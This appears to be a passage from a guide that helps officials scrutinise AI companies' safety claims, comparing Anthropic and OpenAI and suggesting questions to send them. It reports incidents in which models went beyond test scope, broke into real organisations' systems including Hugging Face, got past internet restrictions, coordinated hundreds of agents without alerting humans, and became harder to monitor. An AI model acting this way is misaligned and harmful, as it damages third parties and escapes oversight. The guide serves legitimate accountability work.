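3. Compare it with the previous version (one hour). Look for changes to the thresholds, the decision-maker and the conclusions, then for the company's explanation.
4. Look for an outsider who tested the model (one hour). Search the tester's website as well as the company's. Email the tester first thing in the morning, since a reply may take all day.
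5. Check the record of promises (one hour). Copy out two or three relevant promises in their original wording and mark each one kept, missed, rewritten before it fell due, or impossible to verify.
6. Consult two scorecards of different design (45 minutes), such as one that grades companies' practices and one that grades their written commitments. Use the grade for the relevant subject, not just the overall one.
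7. Write down what remains unknown (one hour). Turn each gap into a question and send the questions to the company before the meeting, so that its staff have time to find the answers.

### "We lead the industry on safety"

Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI, which received the two highest grades from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, each claim to lead on safety when they meet a minister in early December. The claim is too vague to be false, since it could refer to models' behavior, written rules, disclosure, outside testing or research. The official should check each meaning separately.

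Both companies have published narrower versions of the claim. In June, Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better aligned than other developers' models, and in September OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the most aligned model in the world. Both have since released newer models, so the official should ask whether they would make the same claims about Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Comparing versions doesn't favor either company. Anthropic and OpenAI have both loosened their frameworks. In September 2026, Anthropic published a higher estimate of the risk from misaligned behavior, and OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor. Both companies deserve credit for publishing these findings, but the findings weaken any claim that the models are getting safer.

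The best outside evidence on behavior concerns older models. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions in the institute's testing, but that count can't be compared with Mythos 5's nine without knowing how many runs Sol had.

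The institute later recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even when it said, if asked directly, that an attack would cause real harm. Other companies' models showed similar results, but the problems were "particularly prominent in Mythos 5". This counts against Anthropic's June claim, though only on one kind of behavior. OpenAI's record that summer was no better, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face. An official would need an outsider to run both companies' newest models through the same test to say which behaves better.

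OpenAI has the stronger recent record on outside testing. The UK institute tested both of OpenAI's Astra models before release. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its September launch, although it gave access to comparable US organizations. Anthropic had not publicly explained why, and UK officials reportedly thought the company was falling into line with the Trump administration. The decision may have been a one-off, because Anthropic's card for another 2026 model, Claude Opus 5, includes tests by the UK institute. The official should ask whether the institute received Mythos 5.2 before its release.

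Both companies have rewritten their promises to pause, and the Office of Sen. Sanders quoted the original wording to them in a 2026 letter. The letter included OpenAI's 2025 promise that if a model's capabilities became critical, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a Critical rating in November 2026, so the official should ask which safeguards were ready, and on what date.

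Members of Congress have also accused OpenAI of releasing a model in February 2026 without certain safeguards its framework prescribed for models with high cyber risk (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI's reason was that the model couldn't work independently for long periods, but the company acknowledged that it lacked robust tests of that ability. In the closest example at Anthropic, the company narrowed a security standard in May 2025, shortly before having to meet it.

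The Future of Life Institute's scorecard graded Anthropic higher than OpenAI overall, but OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. SaferAI's scorecard put Anthropic's framework one percentage point ahead of OpenAI's, but Anthropic has since replaced that version. To compare disclosure, the official could also check the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, on which both companies scored far below IBM.

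| What "we lead" could mean | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Our newest model behaves better than any competitor's | Uncheckable; one narrow test counts against the older Mythos 5 | Uncheckable; at launch, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra only with its own models |
| Our written safety rules are the strictest | Supported by the July 2026 grades | Contradicted, narrowly |
| We have not weakened our rules | Contradicted | Contradicted |
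| We disclose the most | Supported by one scorecard, contradicted by another | Contradicted by both |
| We allow the most outside testing before release | Contradicted | Supported by the July 2026 index and later UK tests |
| We spend the largest share of our computing power on safety | Uncheckable | Uncheckable |

The official could send the minister a short note: "Neither company has shown that it leads on safety overall. Graders prefer Anthropic's written rules, and OpenAI has recently given the UK institute more access. We can't tell whose newest model behaves better. Both have weakened their promises to pause."

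### What officials have obtained by asking

On August 10, 2026, Greg Casar and other US House Democrats sent 23 numbered questions to OpenAI and 17 to Anthropic about their models' break-ins. They asked both companies to reply by August 24 and to publish the logs. Anthropic replied on the deadline and OpenAI a week later, but neither released the logs.

OpenAI referred the legislators to its own technical report and to reviews by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. In his follow-up letter, Casar (2026) listed important new facts from these documents. About 1,200 agents had coordinated through an improvised message board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. None alerted a human. OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued.

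Casar still called the answer insufficient. The outside investigators had only six days of supervised access and could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had first got past OpenAI's internet restrictions on May 26. OpenAI also hadn't told him how it had classified the models under its own framework, or whether the required safeguards were in place before the test.

Casar was equally critical of Anthropic. The company hadn't told him how many times in the past year a model it used internally had acted outside its authorized limits. It had assured him that the safeguards in its products would have prevented the three break-ins, but his office pointed out that nobody outside the company could test this without the logs. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been only three, and a week later the company disclosed a fourth.

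Casar had to rely on the companies' cooperation because members of the minority party can't call a hearing, compel a witness or issue a subpoena (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). Members of the majority also questioned OpenAI. On August 3, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*). In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and gave the company until October 1 to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*).

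That same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. The request was sensible because those agencies employ people who can judge the answer. In response to both senators, a company spokesperson said OpenAI had already investigated the incident and published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

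An official arranging a meeting can ask for the person who ran the tests or approved the release. For the New York City Council's hearing on October 5, OpenAI, Google and Meta each sent someone who works on policy, while Anthropic sent the head of its Frontier Red Team, according to *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026). *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture, while the companies' representatives stressed their focus on safety. A council member would have needed details of specific tests, dates or decisions to tell who was right.

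BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* has a searchable record of the ten-hour session. Any official can use it to check what a company has already told another government and avoid asking the company to repeat it.

The wording of a question also affects how easily a company can avoid answering it. *U.S. Senators Katie Britt, Brian Schatz, Colleagues Press AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Katie Britt, 2025) reports that in December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators asked eight companies to commit to timely and consistent safety disclosures. A company can answer such a request with another promise. Casar's letters were more specific, but some of his questions combined several requests. In one, he asked what steps the company was taking, whether it would guarantee that nothing similar happened again, and whether it would keep pursuing self-improving AI in the meantime. Casar wrote that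 both companies were silent on the last two points. No company could honestly guarantee that an incident will never recur, but a separate question about self-improving AI would have made their failure to answer it more obvious.

### Ten questions for a company

Several of these questions are adapted from Casar's letters. The ninth comes from New York City's elected watchdog, Jumaane Williams, who asked the companies which guardrail they would resist most (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). The evasive answers are invented.

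| Question | What a good answer contains | What an evasive answer sounds like |
|---|---|---|
| 1. On what measure do you lead, and who is ahead of you on others? | A measure, a date, named competitors and at least one weakness | "Safety is at the heart of everything we do." |
| 2. What test result would have stopped your latest release, and who could have stopped it? | A limit set before the test, a named person, and whether the chief executive can overrule that person | "We take a holistic view of risk." |
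| 3. Which outsiders tested the version you now sell, and which government institutes did not get it before release? | Names, dates, level of access, who controlled publication, and a reason for each omission | "We work closely with leading experts and governments." |
| 4. How many times in the past year did a model act outside its authorized limits within your company? | A number, a definition, how staff searched, and how many cases the company reported to outsiders | "We have published a detailed report on the incident." |
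| 5. How had you classified the models in your last serious incident, and were the required safeguards in place? | The level, the date, the person who decided, and any safeguard that was missing | "We followed our framework throughout." |
| 6. Which safety promises have you weakened since 2023? | The old and new wording, the dates and the reasons | "Our framework is a living document." |
| 7. Could current and former employees bring a safety concern to this office without losing money? | A written yes, with the clause that protects them | "We have a strong speak-up culture." |
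| 8. What do you still not know about your newest model's risks? | Particular gaps, and when the company expects to fill them | "We are always learning." |
| 9. Which proposed safety rule would you oppose most strongly? | One rule, the objection to it and an alternative | "We support balanced regulation." |
| 10. Will you send us the document we have named by the date we have given? | The document, or a reason for each part withheld and an independent person who may read the rest | "We share information where appropriate." |

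The second question is especially useful with OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its internal Safety Advisory Group, so an answer that includes the group but not the override would be incomplete.

For the tenth question, the official could ask both companies for the instructions and scoring rules they gave their models in the tests that led to the break-ins. These would help show whether a test rewarded a model for getting the answer by any means, and much of the text should be readable without technical training. Casar had asked both companies for this material and was still asking on September 2. The reviews by METR and Redwood Research described OpenAI's instructions but did not publish them. An official should check whether either company has released the material since, then send the same request to both:

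"By January 15, 2027, please send us the task instructions and scoring rules for each test in which your models broke into a real organization's systems in 2026. You may remove details that would help an attacker or identify a victim, but please mark each removal and give the reason."

An official would learn more from the full logs, but publishing them might expose attack methods or the victims' data. If a company refuses to publish them for that reason, the official can ask it to let a government security agency read them.

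### Who can help

A government's own AI security institute is the best place to start, because its staff may have tested the model. Even when an institute can't share its findings, it may be able to confirm which version it received, how long it had access, and whether the company's summary is fair. But the UK institute depends on companies to volunteer their models. The Next Web reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, told followers after the Mythos 5.1 report that such an institute "has no teeth". Officials in countries without an institute can write to the British or American one.

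Members can also ask their legislature's research service, such as the Congressional Research Service in the United States or the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology in the United Kingdom. Researchers there don't depend on a company's goodwill. They may not be able to test a model, but they can compare two versions of a framework, check whether a law is in force and find a suitable specialist.

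The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a good source of background on the risks and on what tests can establish. Its references include METR's comparison of safety frameworks, SaferAI's ratings and the study of the White House commitments, so an official can use it to find the original documents. However, it came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the more recent models and incidents that a company will probably want to discuss now.

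Academics can read a system card more critically than an official can. In Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a Norwegian research center compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers judged how transparent and verifiable the documents were, not how safe the models were. An official could ask a local university to do the same for a newer card.

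Before relying on an academic, an official should ask whether that person has received grants, consulting fees, shares or free computing power from any AI company. Someone with no such ties is preferable, but may have less experience with the newest models. If every suitable person has ties, the official can consult two people with ties to different companies and ask each to comment on the other's answer.
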